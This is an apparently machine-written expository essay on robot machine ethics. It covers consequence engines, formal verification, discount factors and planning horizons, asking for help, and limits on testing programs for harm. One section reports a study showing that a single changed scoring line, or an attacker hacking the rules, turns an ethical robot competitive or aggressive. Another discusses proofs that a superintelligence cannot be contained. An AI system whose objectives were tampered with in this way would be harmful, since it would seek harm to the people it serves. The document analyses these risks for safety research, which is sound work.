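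In the third trial, the team added a second stand-in for a human, H2, and both stand-ins headed towards the hole from the same distance. Robot A rescued one of them in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's account in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The paper gives the same results as percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58 per cent of runs and two in 9 per cent.

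### Why the robot wavered

Robot A usually had time to save at least one of the other two robots, H and H2. In videos of the failed runs, A set off towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either. The engine did not favour H or H2 and kept no record of its last decision, so its choice could change every half second. The successful runs depended on luck. The robots' starting positions and times always varied slightly, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one robot first, and A was well on its way before the engine detected danger to the other.

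This behaviour comes from a mismatch in the design. Each simulation assumes that A will keep doing the same thing for the next 10 seconds. On that assumption, going to either H or H2 would work. But the real robot could abandon either plan after half a second, and no simulation included the time lost by turning back. A could therefore make a series of decisions that each looked sensible and still save nobody.

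The team chose not to add a tie-breaking rule, on the grounds that ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom a robot rescues. This is a good reason not to program in a preference for, say, children over adults, but a weaker reason to have no tie-break at all. If the robot had chosen at random and kept to its choice for a few seconds, it would have favoured neither H nor H2, and it would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 runs where both were lost.

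In their slides for a 2015 workshop, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield and colleagues blame the robot's indecision on its lack of memory, but call sticking to the first decision "just as bad". A robot that never changed its decision would keep driving towards someone who had already stopped, or whom it could no longer reach. One compromise is to let the robot change course only when the new option is better by a clear margin, and a later version of the engine used such a margin.

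Robots can also waver when nobody is in danger. *Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) describes two robots, each with its own simulation engine, that had to pass each other like pedestrians. Four times out of five, one robot changed direction first and they passed smoothly. The fifth time, both turned into the same space at once and did a short "dance" before they got by. Such a dance is harmless in a corridor, but two care robots rushing to catch the same falling patient could get in each other's way.

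### Orders, self-preservation and rescue

The next version, the Ethical Layer, added orders. Vanderelst and Winfield tested it on two Nao robots in an arena with two small tables, A and B, as destinations, and they could mark either one as dangerous.

The layer ran about once a second. It first guessed where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze. It then considered up to five places for the robot to go: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path, leaving out any that the robot couldn't reach before the human did. For each place, the simulator predicted where both would end up, and the layer scored each one's safety as

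safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where *d* is the final distance from the danger in metres. Someone standing at the danger scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. The robot's own safety and its orders counted only if the human's safety was above 0.75, which works out at a distance of about 36 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and say that others give similar results.

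The four experiments tested the order of priority in Asimov's laws, with the same program throughout:

1. The robot had table B as its goal, and B was dangerous. The human stood still and gave no order. The robot went to A instead.
2. The set-up was the same, but the human ordered the robot to go to B. The robot obeyed and walked into danger.
3. The human walked towards A, which was now the dangerous table, while the robot was heading for B. The robot intercepted the human, coming closer to the danger than the human did, and then went on to B.
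4. The human did the same, but had first ordered the robot to go to B. The robot disobeyed until it had stopped the human and then carried out the order.

These results show that the intended ranking worked in a very simple setting. The robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second and the human at only 3, which made interception much easier than it would be with a real person. The score also depended only on where each robot finished, so it would count no harm if a person walked through a patch of boiling water and ended up safely on the other side. A robot that has to weigh an immediate injury against a later benefit needs to evaluate what happens along the way as well as at the end.

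Unlike the e-pucks, this layer imposed its preferred option only if that option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin stopped the robot from switching because of small measurement errors. Vanderelst and Winfield didn't repeat the test with two humans in danger, and the margin might not have solved that case. If both rescues scored the same, neither would lead by 0.2, and the layer might never order the robot to start.

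### What a ten-second forecast misses

Winfield and Blackmore's typical engine in 2022 simulated about 30 actions, 10 seconds ahead, every half second, as in the e-puck trials. Ten seconds is long enough to foresee a collision or a fall but far too short to foresee most of the benefits that justify hurting a patient. An engine that looks only this far ahead would therefore reject both an appendectomy and a tiring session of rehabilitation exercise.

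Repeated decisions can make the problem worse. Suppose a care robot that forecasts only the next 10 seconds accompanies an elderly woman who is unsteady on her feet. Over 10 seconds, sitting down is almost always safer for her than walking, so the robot keeps persuading her to sit. After a month she has lost much of the strength in her legs and is more likely to fall whenever she stands. The forecasts were all correct, but none extended far enough to include this harm.

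A designer can partly make up for a short horizon by including later consequences in the harm scores. Falling into a hole gets a 10 because of the broken bones and weeks in hospital that follow, which the simulator doesn't show. The score then serves as a value function, summarising everything expected to happen after the simulation stops. But someone has to supply the number, and the right number depends on who is harmed. A 4 may be about right for bumping into a healthy adult but much too low for an 85-year-old with brittle bones, who could break a hip.

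Simulating further ahead takes more computation. The e-puck's engine had 300 seconds of simulated time to divide among its options, so it could have simulated a full minute ahead only by cutting those options from 30 to 5. Simulating a whole day would have taken 144 seconds for each action. Faster computers have made this less of a constraint, but they don't change the fact that a person's movements become harder to predict with every second.

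Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, made the predictions more realistic. Their robot had to get through a narrow corridor full of other robots, and its simulator predicted how those robots would react to the walls and to one another. It treated an action as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimetres at any point in the simulation, so it did count what happened on the way. Winfield, in *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, reports that the robot ran an average of 8 to 10 simulations at each time step.

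This engine still followed just one action through each simulation. A robot that decides every half second makes 20 decisions in 10 seconds. With 30 options each time, there are 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which is why Blum and colleagues call searching the full tree impractical. The engine therefore couldn't plan a harm as the first step towards a benefit. It could find that pushing someone would stop her falling, but not that pushing her aside would let the robot reach the emergency switch afterwards, unless a designer had combined the two steps into one action.

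### What the formal proof covers

Trials only show what happens in the runs someone has tried. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore uses *model checking*, in which software checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a program.

They rewrote the engine to make this possible, ranking humans above robots. The new version first keeps the actions with the lowest total danger to humans, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest danger to the robot. The controller takes whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal. This is closer to the rule in the original paper than to the e-puck's actual program, which added scores together.

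The first check used a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. The robot could move to any square in one turn, and each human had a 50 per cent chance per turn of moving towards the hole. The software proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot had detected the danger and had a clear path to that human. It couldn't rule out all falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. A further calculation showed that the first human never fell and the second fell in 71.9 per cent of cases.

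This lopsided result was in effect due to a rule for saving time, not the ethical ranking. On the robot's first turn nobody was in danger yet, so all the safe squares were equally good for the humans, and the robot took the one nearest its goal, in the far corner. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second human. The robot didn't foresee this because it forecast only one move. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing randomly among equally suitable squares would have changed the outcome.

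For the second check, they tested the engine separately from its environment. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. The software explored all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each alternative would also put the robot in the hole or would hurt the human.

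The ranking is so strict that the robot would destroy itself to avoid a slight bump. Dennis and colleagues count this as a weakness, since their language can't express that a very bad outcome for the robot might matter more than a minor one for a human. The weakness can also affect people, because a care robot that destroys itself to spare one resident a bruise can't help another resident who falls that night.

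The engine adds up danger across all the humans, so several small harms can outweigh a serious one. If a bump scores 4 and a fall scores 10, bumping three people scores 12, so the robot would let one person fall into the hole instead. The scores could be wrong even if there is a proof that the program follows them.

The theorem also doesn't show that the predictions are right. If the simulator predicts that a push will stop a fall when it will cause one, the engine will choose the push, and the theorem will still be true. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as good as its simulator. They add that it rates an outcome as equally bad in every context and can't detect when an action will leave it with only unethical options next.

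In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later extended the proof to a controller that ran on real robots. They added a planner that generates rescues by itself, whereas an ordinary ethical governor can only veto what the controller proposes. They also added an "ethical black box", which records what the layer evaluated and the reasons for its choice. They wrote the decision rules in a form that model-checking software could read, and verified that the rules conformed to Asimov's laws. They say it is possible to show that a robot's behaviour is well founded, in the sense that "its actions are taken for the right reasons", but not that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

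In their supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues prove that the robot's comparisons between options are consistent. The proof assumes that if position x is closer to a danger than y, and y is closer than z, then x is closer than z. This is safe to assume for distance, but it would be much less safe for harm, because comparisons of harm can be circular, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example.

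### One changed line

An engine that can predict what will hurt someone can also be used to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One Nao robot stood in for the human player, and a second acted as an assistant that, unlike the player, knew which button was correct. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button, and it assumed the player would follow its advice.

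For each option, the assistant's program predicted where both robots would end up and gave each a value that rose with its distance from the wrong button. A single line then turned these two values into a score. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line:

| Score used | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's value | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button |
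| The assistant's own value | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant goes to the correct button and leaves the player to lose |
| Minus the player's value | Assistant points to the wrong button | Assistant does nothing |

The three versions of the robot are called ethical, competitive and aggressive. The aggressive robot gains nothing from its behaviour. It uses the same forecasts as the ethical robot, but looks for the worst outcome for the player instead of the best.

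Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". Reversing the sign of any objective makes a program seek what it used to avoid. They identify three ways someone might make that change in a real robot. A manufacturer could build in subtle behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or an attacker could hack the rules. They consider hacking the most serious and imagine someone turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encryption would help, as would requiring the robot to check its rules against a secure server, but they doubt either would stop a determined attacker.

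They also argue that explicit ethical rules make robots "uniquely vulnerable", because a few lines of code control so much of their behaviour. This seems too strong. A driverless car that picks the path with the lowest predicted injury, as in Goodall's formula, has the same weakness whether or not anyone calls its software ethical. The danger comes from using a forecast of how people will get hurt to compute the score that guides the car's movements. A simpler car that brakes for any obstacle has no such forecast for an attacker to reverse.

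The argument applies especially to robots that are allowed to hurt people for their own good. Such a robot needs permission to exceed the ordinary limits on contact, so a corrupted score could do more damage than in a robot that is never allowed to push anyone. One partial defence is to keep some limits outside the engine. If separate hardware caps the force of a push at the level a genuine rescue needs, reversing the score can't make the robot push harder than that, although it could still make the robot push someone towards the hole.

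### From ethical robots to safety standards

Winfield has changed his view twice. In his 2025 talk, he says he thought a robot with ethical rules was impossible until 2014, when he realised that ordinary robot simulators could supply the forecasts. After the first trials, he asked how ethical his robot was. According to Robohub (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him it was ethical in a limited sense, because it judged actions by their consequences. In the first version of their shell-game paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots, so long as laws and regulators prevented misuse.

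In the 2018 Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Alan Winfield writes that he had thought two years earlier that the benefits outweighed the risks, but "Now I'm not so sure." He and Vanderelst concluded that the risk of tampering raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

The title of the 2025 talk shows that he still thinks we "probably shouldn't" build them. He also says that no ethical robots are in real-world use and none seem likely for some years. He considers the ethics of the people who make and use robots much more pressing. He has since worked on standards for it, which he discusses in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

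Winfield's alternative is what the philosopher James Moor called an *implicit* ethical agent, a machine whose design makes harm unlikely without any reasoning about ethics. Winfield's example in the talk is the blunt plastic knife served with airline food. The contact limits for factory robots work the same way. These limits are much harder to turn against people than a consequence engine, but they also prevent the original rescue if it needs more force than they allow. A robot that can't compare the harm of a bump with the harm of a fall has to let the person fall, unless its designers foresaw the case and gave it a fixed response.

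*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the proof by Dennis and colleagues as related work, along with attempts at validation, which tests whether a machine's ethical choices are good. One method it describes compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This could catch a machine that wrongly lets one person fall to avoid bumping three, an error the formal proof can't catch.

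*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, and proposes judging a robot's behaviour over a longer period. A running total, which the paper calls "mechanical guilt", records how far the robot has departed from acceptable behaviour, and people can inspect it while the robot works. For the care robot that keeps an elderly woman in her chair, this total could grow over a month even if each decision added very little. The designer would still have to recognise her loss of strength as a harm and give the robot a way to measure it.

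## Planning further ahead: time limits, discounting and uncertainty

An elderly woman whose care robot keeps her in her chair loses her strength over weeks, which a ten-second simulation can't show. To weigh effects like this, a robot has to count what happens long after it acts. Engineers usually do this by *discounting*. For every time step that a reward lies ahead, they multiply it once by a *discount factor*, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The value function from the first section then becomes

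V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

The sum can go on forever because the later terms shrink towards zero. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 10 steps away counts for about 90 per cent of its full value, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent.

Suppose an action does a harm of 1 now and brings a benefit of 2 after *n* steps. A robot with discount factor γ accepts this trade if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. With γ at 0.95, it refuses if the benefit is more than 13 steps away. With γ at 0.99, it refuses beyond 68 steps. For a robot that makes two decisions a second, as the e-pucks did, those limits are about 6.5 and 34 seconds. At either value of γ, the robot would refuse to hurt a patient for a benefit twice as large that arrived the next morning.

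### How a setting for the computer becomes a moral one

Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that economists and engineers use the discount factor for different purposes. Economists use it to describe how willing people are to give up something now for something later. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards, it also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite and helps the computation settle on an answer. Engineers therefore often treat it as a setting to tune.

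The computation relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over actions *a* of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The program starts with a guess for every state and applies the equation to all of them again and again. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so a smaller γ gives an accurate answer sooner. The table shows how this affects the trade of 1 now for 2 later, at two decisions a second:

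| Discount factor | Longest wait the robot accepts | Sweeps that guarantee an error below 1 per cent of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.5 seconds | 90 |
| 0.99 | 34 seconds | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 58 minutes | 46,050 |
| 0.99999987 | 31 days | about 35 million |

An engineer who chooses a discount factor of 0.99 because the program trains well also decides how much a patient's future matters. At that setting, a benefit an hour away counts for about 4 × 10⁻³² of its size, so no realistic benefit that far off could justify a pinprick. Besides taking more computing time, a higher factor can make learning less stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found this when training a program to adjust a search algorithm, although higher factors also helped with long-range planning.

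When a robot weighs a harm against a later benefit, the discount setting affects which harms the robot accepts as well as how the calculation runs. In some other problems, the choice of setting is only technical. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) covers whether a machine can reach a target while avoiding danger, and describes the role of discounting there as numerical rather than semantic. With two of the four settings tested, the calculation appeared to finish too early to produce a usable controller.

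A faster computer can make the robot more short-sighted. If an engineer uses it to raise the decision rate from 2 to 20 a second and leaves γ at 0.99, the limit falls from 34 seconds to 3.4. Keeping it at 34 seconds would require a γ of about 0.999. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the discount factor is part of the objective and shouldn't be confused with the time between samples. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which concerns robots that handle objects, avoids the problem by setting γ = e^(−λh), where *h* is the length of a step and λ is a fixed rate per unit of time.

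Discounting can also make a robot put off a worthwhile task for ever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0 and its goal is 5. The penalty for each step is one more than the number of the position where the step starts, so the penalties for reaching the goal add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and then stop. Staying at 0 brings a penalty of 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the total penalty is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for staying and 11.4 for going, so the robot never leaves.

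The same calculation could apply to a patient with a constant ache and a treatment that hurts more each day for five days and then cures her. A robot would leave her in pain for life if its discount factor were 0.9 a day, but would treat her if it were 0.92. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of factor can prevent this failure, but call discounting in robotics "a large and dangerous deviation from truecost", meaning the real physical cost. They prefer to end the task at the goal, which keeps the sum finite without a discount. This suits surgery better than caring for someone over many years, which has no natural end.

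### Cutting off the forecast

A planner can instead give full weight to everything up to a fixed horizon and ignore anything after it. A benefit that arrives after the horizon then makes no difference, however large it is. Under discounting, a larger benefit can make up for a longer wait. With γ at 0.99, doubling the benefit from 2 to 4 extends the acceptable wait from 68 steps to 137.

The cut-off also lets a planner ignore any harm that comes after it. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, imagine a killer robot that escapes blame because its victim dies a week after its preparations. They ask whether, if a week is too short, the limit should be a month or a year. Such a limit can lead to harm even when the planner has no murderous goal. If one way of lifting a patient strains her back immediately and another injures it just after the forecast ends, the planner will choose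 the second, however much worse the injury is.

Lin and Kocsis (2026), in *CarlHOI*, deal with a short horizon by adding an estimated value for the state in which the forecast ends. They simulated teams of humanoid robots carrying furniture past obstacles. Every half second, a planner compares nine commands, such as turning 30 degrees to one side, by predicting the next 1.5 seconds in nine steps. To get around a wall, the team must first move away from its goal, and 1.5 seconds may be too short to show any benefit from the detour. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score for each command is

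J = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁸r₉ + γ⁹V(end).

Each *r* is the predicted progress towards the goal, minus penalties for touching a wall or for failing, such as by dropping the load. V(end) estimates the reward still to come, and the planner learns this estimate from the results of recorded runs. A γ of 0.97 discounts the estimate to 76 per cent of its value.

When four robots carried a table, the full planner succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs through a narrow passage and 55.1 per cent of runs on a longer obstacle course. Without the estimate, it succeeded in 59.2 and 34.8 per cent. With no planner, the robots succeeded in 55.4 and 27.7 per cent, so removing the estimate eliminated about three-quarters of the planner's advantage on the obstacle course.

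A surgical robot could use the same method, with an estimated value for a patient who has a closed wound and no appendix, so it wouldn't have to simulate her recovery day by day. But the estimate would depend on how earlier patients fared. If many of them caught infections on a dirty ward that has since been cleaned, the robot would undervalue surgery until someone updated its data. The discount factor would need to change too. In Lin and Kocsis's system, progress made 10 seconds later counts for only 16 per cent of its full value, which is reasonable for carrying a table but useless for a recovery that takes a month.

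### What short-sighted planning costs

In *Courteous Anticipation*, Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026) measured how much ignoring later tasks worsens robots' performance in simulated homes and restaurants. Their restaurant has three robots. Only the cook can use the stove, only the cleaner can wash dishes and only the server can serve food. Tasks arrive one at a time, and no robot knows which task will come next.

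When the cleaner has to clear a table, a short-sighted planner has it leave the dirty bowl on the nearest counter, because that is quickest. If the cook later needs a clean bowl, it may have to interrupt the cleaner, which adds 100 seconds. The "courteous" planner considers both the time the present task takes and the expected time for every robot's next task. It has the cleaner wash the bowl immediately, which takes longer now but saves time later.

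In the restaurant, this reduced the average time per task from 377 seconds to 299, or by 20.5 per cent. A planner that considered only the acting robot's own future tasks averaged 321 seconds. In a home with two robots, the courteous planner cut the average time by 10.4 per cent compared with the short-sighted one. Looking ahead also reduced the average for a cook working alone, from 510 seconds to 456, but for a cleaner working alone the reduction was only 1 per cent.

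Short-sighted planning was a greater disadvantage when its consequences were harder to put right. As Talukder and colleagues raised the time penalty for asking another robot for help from 0 to 300 seconds, the average total penalty, measured in robots' time, rose by 66.5 per cent for the short-sighted planner and 43.1 per cent for the courteous one. Nobody gets hurt in the simulation, so the percentages don't carry over to patients, but the pattern probably does, since a medical mistake is often much harder to put right than a dirty bowl.

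Planning further ahead also took longer. When help counted as 100 seconds, the courteous planner needed about 30 seconds to plan each task, while the short-sighted one needed a tenth of a second. A half-minute delay is acceptable for kitchen tasks but too long when a person is falling.

### An uncertain future and a less important one

There are two common reasons for discounting later welfare. One is that forecasts become less reliable further ahead. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), a theoretical study of competing AI agents, scores harm at several points in the future and gives less weight to those where the forecast is less certain. The other is that "humans prefer immediate reward", which is the reason *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) gives for discounting later welfare.

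Probabilities are a better way to handle uncertainty than discounting. If a treatment does a harm of 1 and has an 80 per cent chance of a benefit of 2, its expected benefit is 1.6, which already allows for the chance of failure. Discounting the benefit for uncertainty as well would count the same doubt twice. Discounting also shrinks later harms, not just later benefits. Not knowing whether a drug damages the liver after ten years is a reason to be careful, but a robot that discounts for uncertainty would treat the possible damage as close to zero.

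A discount factor can represent a real probability in one situation, when every step carries the same small chance that everything ends and nothing more can happen to the patient, good or bad. If that chance is 1 per cent, the probability of getting through *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, the same weight that a discount factor of 0.99 would give. But at two decisions a second, this would mean a 70 per cent chance that the patient's future ends within a minute, which is far too high for a routine operation. Lin and Kocsis keep the two ideas separate by multiplying each predicted reward by the chance that the run is still going and then by the discount factor.

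*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that a single discount factor often can't capture people's attitudes to both delay and risk. A patient might be willing to wait two years for the full benefit of a new hip but refuse a 5 per cent risk of dying on the operating table. Lowering the discount factor, γ, to make a robot more cautious about her death would also make it give less weight to her future ability to walk.

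If a robot discounts later benefits because the patient prefers benefits sooner, the discount rate should come from her. She may have good reason to put off a painful treatment until after her daughter's wedding. A designer who fixes the rate at the factory has made that decision for her, probably without realising it.

Copying a patient's preferences exactly can cause trouble too. Suppose she gives anything *t* days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), and an exercise session causes a harm of 1 that day and a benefit of 1.8 the next. Ten days beforehand, the harm weighs 0.09 and the benefit 0.15, so she agrees to the session. On the day, the harm weighs 1 and the benefit 0.9, so she cancels. A robot that used her weights would keep scheduling exercise and never start it. With a constant discount factor, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so waiting doesn't reverse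 the decision. To respect her wishes, the robot would still need to know whether to follow her earlier choice or her later one.

### One patient now or several later

Looking further ahead can lead a robot to a decision that many people would find appalling. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Its jobs range from fetching water to reviving someone. Travelling drains its battery, and once the robot starts recharging, it can't stop until the battery is full.

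In their hardest case, the robot is in a room with a patient who needs reviving. It has enough power to revive him but not to get back to the charger afterwards, and other patients are fairly certain to need reviving later. Suppose two later patients each have an 80 per cent chance of needing the robot, and it would revive everyone it tried to. Reviving the first patient saves one life, while leaving to recharge saves 1.6 on average. A planner that maximises expected lives saved therefore leaves him to die.

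Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay. They say that at least some ethicists would agree, and that even those who don't would probably oppose building a robot that leaves. Their main reason is that people who saw a robot turn away from a dying patient and head for its charger wouldn't trust it again. They add that someone could construct a case like this whatever values the designer assigned to the outcomes, and conclude that such robots need explicit constraints that rule out some decisions in advance.

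The argument from trust is about consequences, because more patients might die if they stopped calling the robot. A planner could therefore include it in principle. Baum and colleagues answer that only a full moral agent would take all such effects into account, and that today's robots are not full moral agents. This is a good practical reason for a constraint, though it doesn't show that the first patient's life matters more than the later patients'. In the invented example, the constraint loses 0.6 of a life each time the case arises.

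Heavy discounting would also make the robot stay. If the later emergencies were an hour away, a robot with γ at 0.99 would give them almost no weight and revive the patient in front of it. It would match the ethicists' choice only by coincidence, because it would be ignoring the later patients. For the same reason, it would refuse to perform a useful operation whose benefits came later.

A better plan would prevent the dilemma. The robot could recharge during quiet periods and always keep enough power for one revival and the trip back. It could also call a nurse. The constraint would then matter only when these precautions failed, and staying with the patient would rarely lead to another death.

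### What it is worth to ask first

Calling a nurse takes time, so a robot needs a way to judge when asking is worthwhile. In *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, van Otterlo (2018) works through an example adapted from Abel, MacGlashan and Littman. A robot has to fetch a valuable object from a room with a 50 per cent chance of being on fire. It doesn't know whether its operator cares more about the object or the robot, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

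If there is a fire, the short route has a 70 per cent chance of damaging the robot, and the long route has a 5 per cent chance of losing the object. Saving the object scores 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one, and losing it scores −10. Damage to the robot scores −20 if the operator values the robot more and −5 otherwise. The long route is therefore worth

0.975 × 6 − 0.025 × 10 = 5.6,

and the short route is worth

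10 − 0.35 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5) = 5.625.

The robot can also ask the operator what matters more, which lowers its score by 0.5. In this plan, it asks only if there is a fire and takes the short route otherwise. With the answer, it can choose the right route each time, and its expected score rises to 7.675.

Most of this improvement comes from knowing whether the room is on fire. The two plans without a question fix the robot's route in advance, while the plan with the question lets it check for fire first. A robot that checked for fire, took the long route whenever it found one and asked nobody would score 7.6 on the same numbers, so the question itself adds only 0.075.

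| Robot's plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 5.6 |
| Always take the short route | 5.625 |
| Check for fire, and take the long route if there is one | 7.6 |
| Check for fire, ask if there is one, then choose | 7.675 |

A question is worth asking if the answer might change what the robot does and the improvement outweighs the downside of asking. Here, the answer changes the route only when there is a fire and the operator cares more about the object. The same question could be worth far more if a person's life depended on the choice. For example, a care robot about to restrain a confused patient could learn by asking a nurse that the patient always walks the corridor at that hour and is safe.

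The penalty that a designer sets for asking a question is therefore another setting with moral consequences. Van Otterlo also discusses a deliberately absurd problem in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake or to kill people. Asking is the agent's best option when there is no penalty. In a version with seven potential victims, a 20-point penalty for asking makes killing them the best option. A designer who raises the penalty to stop a robot from bothering busy nurses could similarly lead it to do some lesser harm instead of asking.

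### Harm that nobody can undo

Discounting is especially misleading about permanent harm. If a disability subtracts 1 point at every step of a very long life, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points when γ is 0.99. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) gives the same expression as a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead a program takes into account. At that value of γ, a robot that makes two decisions a second would give a lifelong disability no more weight than 50 seconds of the same disability counted without discounting.

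Predicting a single average future can also hide permanent harm. If a robot might either slip into a hole or pass safely beside it, the average path may show only a slightly crooked walk. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) tested this in a simulated task with a trap. Every planner that sampled several possible futures succeeded at least 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for a planner that used one predicted future.

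A robot can also demand stronger evidence before an action that it can't reverse. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes such a rule for robots that repair equipment on the Moon. The robot may take a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false, but it may take an irreversible one only after verifying every precondition. For example, it can reach for a spare part without first checking that the slot holds one, because reaching into an empty slot wastes only a few seconds. Before removing a module from a unit, it must confirm that the power is off, because removing the module with the power on would destroy hardware.

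In surgery, this rule would let a robot move its camera on a reasonable guess but require it to confirm the patient's identity, her consent and the position of an artery before cutting. The rule works less well when waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since an appendix may rupture while the robot confirms the last detail. A medical version would have to weigh the permanent harm of acting too soon against that of acting too late.

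Many actions fall between reversible and irreversible. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) considers the cost of undoing an action whose outcome is uncertain, and suggests that an agent consult a human first if it can't guarantee that it could undo the action at an acceptable cost. Estimating that cost is harder for robots than for software, which can often restore a saved copy. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a failed physical action may change the materials, tools and positions of objects without leaving a complete record. For example, a surgeon can stitch a cut, but the patient will still have a scar and may have nerve damage that nobody has noticed.

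Learning by trial and error is particularly dangerous when some errors are permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Because the payoffs are multiplied rather than added, good rounds can't make up for a disaster. Small risks also accumulate quickly. A robot that is 99.9 per cent safe at each decision has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe, and at two decisions a second that takes about eight minutes.

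Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can ask less and less often while coming close to the mentor's level of safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a similar agent that acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. This approach depends on the robot recognising that a situation is unfamiliar. A surgical robot, for example, may not detect that a patient's organs are in unusual positions until it has started cutting.

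### The limits of testing for harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no test can determine, for every robot's program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

A perfect test for harm is impossible, because it could be used to find out whether any program T stops, and no program can do that for every T. Someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people only if T stopped, because otherwise it would never reach the harmful part. Testing the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops.

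This rules out a single test that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of particular programs, as Dennis and colleagues did for their consequence engine. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs work for restricted kinds of software, including train scheduling. They argue that the restrictions would be unworkable for a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, because it would have to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the whole world. A surgical robot with a fixed list of movements and a time limit on each calculation doesn't need to do either.

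Predicting what will happen to the patient is harder for such a robot, because no proof about its software can establish whether her wound will become infected. Génova and colleagues add that a robot's own actions change the future it is trying to predict. A care robot that walks beside a frail man to catch him if he falls may make him confident enough to try the stairs.

Génova and colleagues point out that traditional ethics avoids some of this difficulty by judging people mainly by what they intend. A First Law written that way would forbid a robot from intending to injure anyone, though they acknowledge that this would first require explaining what it means for a robot to intend something. A robot with good intentions would also still need to forecast the results of its actions, just as a surgeon who means to heal is careless if she hasn't checked whether the operation works.

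Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no general test can exist and suggest designing systems that don't need one. Engineers would build each system from operations already proved acceptable and guarantee that it reaches a final state after a limited number of steps. A surgical robot that stops on time could still leave the patient with an open wound, so it also needs a safe way to finish or hand over the operation from every point at which it might stop.

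## Combining harm and benefit: weighted sums, limits and rankings

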